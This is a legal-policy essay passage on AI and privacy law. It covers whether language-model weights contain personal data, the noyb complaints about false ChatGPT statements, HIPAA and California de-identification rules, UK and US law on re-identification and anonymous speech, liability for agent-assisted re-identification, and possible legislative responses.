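Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. If they did, everyone who runs a copy of the model might owe duties to the people whose data it contains. A language model breaks its training text into fragments and stores numerical relations between them, so in the authority's view the weights contain no information about a particular person. On that view, people could still exercise their rights over what users type in and what the model produces, but not over the model itself, and unlawful training would not automatically make it unlawful to use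 the finished model.

The EDPB took a different view that December, in Opinion 28/2024. It regards a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract data about the people in the training set, and that ordinary queries could produce such data, even by accident. Regulators have to assess each model individually. If a model retains personal data, a company that deploys it should check whether its developer trained it lawfully.

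The extraction experiments fit the EDPB's position better than Hamburg's. GPT-2 reproduced one person's full contact details from a single training document, which is hard to explain if its weights held no information about that person. But Hamburg's position has a practical advantage. Thousands of people have downloaded open models, and under the EDPB's approach, each organisation among them might have to answer strangers' requests about weights it can't read.

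The 2026 draft adds a useful test that compares two versions of a dataset, one with John Smith's records and one without. If both support the same inference about Smith, the inference comes from general knowledge and not from his data. By this test, a model that recites someone's unguessable phone number shows that it contains data about that person, but a model that guesses Melbourne from a writer's mention of a hook turn may be using only general knowledge. Running the test directly would mean training a large model twice, with and without the person's data, which almost nobody can afford. Staufer's comparison between a real name and similar invented ones is a cheaper, rougher version.

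The closest rulings on whether a model's weights can contain personal data come from copyright cases. In November 2025, a Munich court held at first instance that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, the English High Court had held that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. Neither court ruled on personal data, but if weights can contain a lyric, it is hard to see why they can't contain an address. In a data protection case in May 2025, a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, but that case was about whether Meta could use the posts, not what the model would retain.

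Since January 2025, California's privacy statute has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it.

### Correcting and erasing false statements

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask an organisation to correct or erase data about them. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and couldn't block it without also blocking other information about the person.

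A second complaint concerned a private person. In March 2025, noyb told the Norwegian regulator that ChatGPT had described a man with no criminal record as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made the accusation more believable. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it could search the web for his name. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and that a general warning about mistakes does not remove the duty to be accurate.

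Hamburg's approach would require OpenAI to stop the false answer, which an output filter might do. But to filter out a false claim about one man without blocking answers about other people with his name, the company has to keep enough information to tell them apart. If the weights count as personal data, the man could also ask for changes to the model itself, although developers can't yet show reliably that unlearning has removed a fact.

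These rights are also of little use to someone who never learns that a dossier about them exists.

### American rules for de-identified data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends largely on who holds the data. HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers most healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. Its privacy rule gives them two ways to de-identify a record, after which they can share it freely.

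- Under the *safe harbor* method, they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full dates and most of the ZIP code. They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.
- Under *expert determination*, a qualified person has to conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and document the analysis.

The safe harbor deals well with attacks like Sweeney's. It allows the first three digits of a ZIP code only where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. In the smallest such area, about 125 people would share a patient's sex and birth year, if ages were spread evenly over 80 years. But a doctor's note might also mention something true of one person in 1,000, which would probably single out the patient. The safe harbor's list of details to remove ends with any other unique characteristic, so the hospital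 should remove that detail too, if it notices it. Expert determination is better suited to free text because the expert can test a file with current agents.

HIPAA generally doesn't stop an outside recipient of de-identified patient data from re-identifying the patients. California forbids this if the data was de-identified under HIPAA, with exceptions that include medical research and contracts to test the de-identification.

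California's general privacy law treats data as de-identified only if a business can't reasonably use it to infer information about a particular person or link it to them. The business must also promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. But the law covers only companies above certain sizes, so it doesn't apply to a stalker acting alone. It also excludes much of what people have made public themselves, so an agent that reads open forum posts may fall outside it.

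### Scattered facts and anonymous speech

In its 1989 practical obscurity case, *Reporters Committee*, the Supreme Court recognised that a compiled file can invade privacy even if every entry is already public somewhere. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record under the freedom of information law. The court let the FBI withhold it, because searching courthouses across the country is very different from reading one computerised summary. The ruling limits what the government has to disclose, but it doesn't forbid a private person from compiling the same summary.

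In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to police surveillance. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, partly because such records reveal so much about a person's life and are so cheap to collect. Lawyers have since argued that police may also need a warrant to combine facts, even if they could collect each one without a warrant. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 2021, when it ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to track people's movements across the city.

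The argument fits AI agents well in that they aggregate information cheaply. It is weaker for forum users, who choose to post, than for phone users, who can hardly avoid creating location records. Forum users' best reply is that they chose to publish each comment but not the profile that an agent can build from all of them.

American law also protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Some state courts apply a related principle when someone wants a website to reveal who wrote a post. In New Jersey's *Dendrite* case (2001), the court required the plaintiff to try to notify the writer, specify the statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. A judge then weighs the strength of the claim against the writer's right to anonymity.

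These tests protect people only while the website's records are the easiest way to identify them. An employer who can use an AI agent to identify a critic doesn't need a subpoena, so no judge considers whether the complaint has merit.

### Britain's re-identification offence

Section 171 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. It is also an offence to knowingly use the result. The penalty is a fine. There are defences for preventing crime, for journalism in the public interest, and for people who reasonably believe the data is about themselves.

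Researchers who test de-identification have their own defence. They must reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, not intend to cause damage or distress, and notify the regulator or the responsible organisation without undue delay, within 72 hours if feasible. Li told Anthropic about the identifiable interviews the day after their release, so a British researcher who did the same would meet the deadline.

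The offence fits edited interviews and hospital records much better than forum posts, because forum users choose their own made-up names and no organisation de-identifies what they post. A prosecutor might argue that the forum de-identifies posts by hiding e-mail addresses, but that would stretch the wording. The offence would probably not cover most of the pseudonymous accounts in the matching experiments.

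### Who would be liable

Suppose a supervisor uses a chatbot to find out which scientist gave the peat interview, then dismisses that person for criticising colleagues.

The supervisor has the weakest defence. An employer in the EU who re-identifies a critic is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, and curiosity is unlikely to be enough. A private person may be exempt if the search is purely personal, but loses that exemption by posting the name publicly. In the United States, the scientist might have to rely on employment, harassment or privacy claims, which vary by state. Illinois, for example, lets victims of doxxing sue.

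The publisher of the interview also faces legal risk, as the €50,000 award against the European Commission shows. In the EU, people can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the GDPR, unless the publisher proves that it was in no way responsible. It is less clear whether a publisher is liable if the file was anonymous when published and agents only later became able to identify the people in it. An American publisher is most at risk if it promised anonymity, because regulators can treat a broken promise as deceptive. Netflix settled a lawsuit in 2010 over film ratings it had released, and cancelled a second contest.

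The developer's position is the least settled. In 2014, the EU's top court held Google responsible under data protection law for the personal data in its search results, and an agent that gathers facts about a named person does something similar. A developer could argue that the customer chose the target and that the developer only processed data on the customer's behalf. This argument is stronger for a business tool than for a consumer chatbot. A developer who publishes open weights and never sees a request is even further removed from the processing.

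New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not a breach of privacy alone. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

American developers may try to rely on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content, but it is unclear whether it covers text that a model writes. In 2025, a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because the journalist who received it did not believe it. A person whom a model wrongly identified would have a stronger case if the answer was plausible and a supervisor believed it.

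### What lawmakers could do

The best argument for banning re-identification itself is that the ban would apply whichever model someone uses, without restricting ordinary searches or research data. Companies with lawyers and reputations to protect would probably obey it. It would deter a stalker much less, because the victim of a private search may never find out. A ban can also discourage researchers from looking for weaknesses in data protection. Australia's government proposed a similar offence in 2016, after researchers exposed flaws in a public health dataset. Critics objected that it would punish such work, and the bill lapsed in 2019. In the United States, a broad ban would also face free speech challenges, because the First Amendment often protects people who publish true information they obtained lawfully.

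Restricting tools would put the duty on a small number of developers and hosts, who can see when one customer submits thousands of profiles. The EU already bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately. A similar ban for text is harder to write, because an agent that re-identifies people can also find sources for a student. Requiring developers to test models for re-identification before release would be more practical, and the requirement could apply to open models too. Testing would show how dangerous a model is, but it couldn't stop anyone from using a model that is already available.

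Of these options, only limits on releasing data also work against future models, because an attacker can't analyse an unpublished file. They suit confidential interviews and medical notes better than court rulings, which the public needs to read. They don't help with posts already online, but rules for data brokers could remove some home addresses. California's Delete Act lets residents use a single request to ask every registered broker to delete their data.

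The case for limiting government use of re-identification is that a state can arrest or deport the people it identifies, and can combine public posts with records that nobody else has. Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI gives governments "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". Lawmakers could require a warrant before an agency identifies an anonymous speaker or builds a dossier on someone, with an exception for emergencies. Police would object that they need to trace threats and child abuse quickly, and that anyone else is allowed to read the same posts.

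A warrant rule would also have to cover data and dossiers that agencies buy, or agencies could pay a contractor to do the search. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but it lapsed without a Senate vote. A warrant rule should be easier to enforce than a ban on private searches, because agencies keep records and courts can exclude unlawfully obtained evidence.
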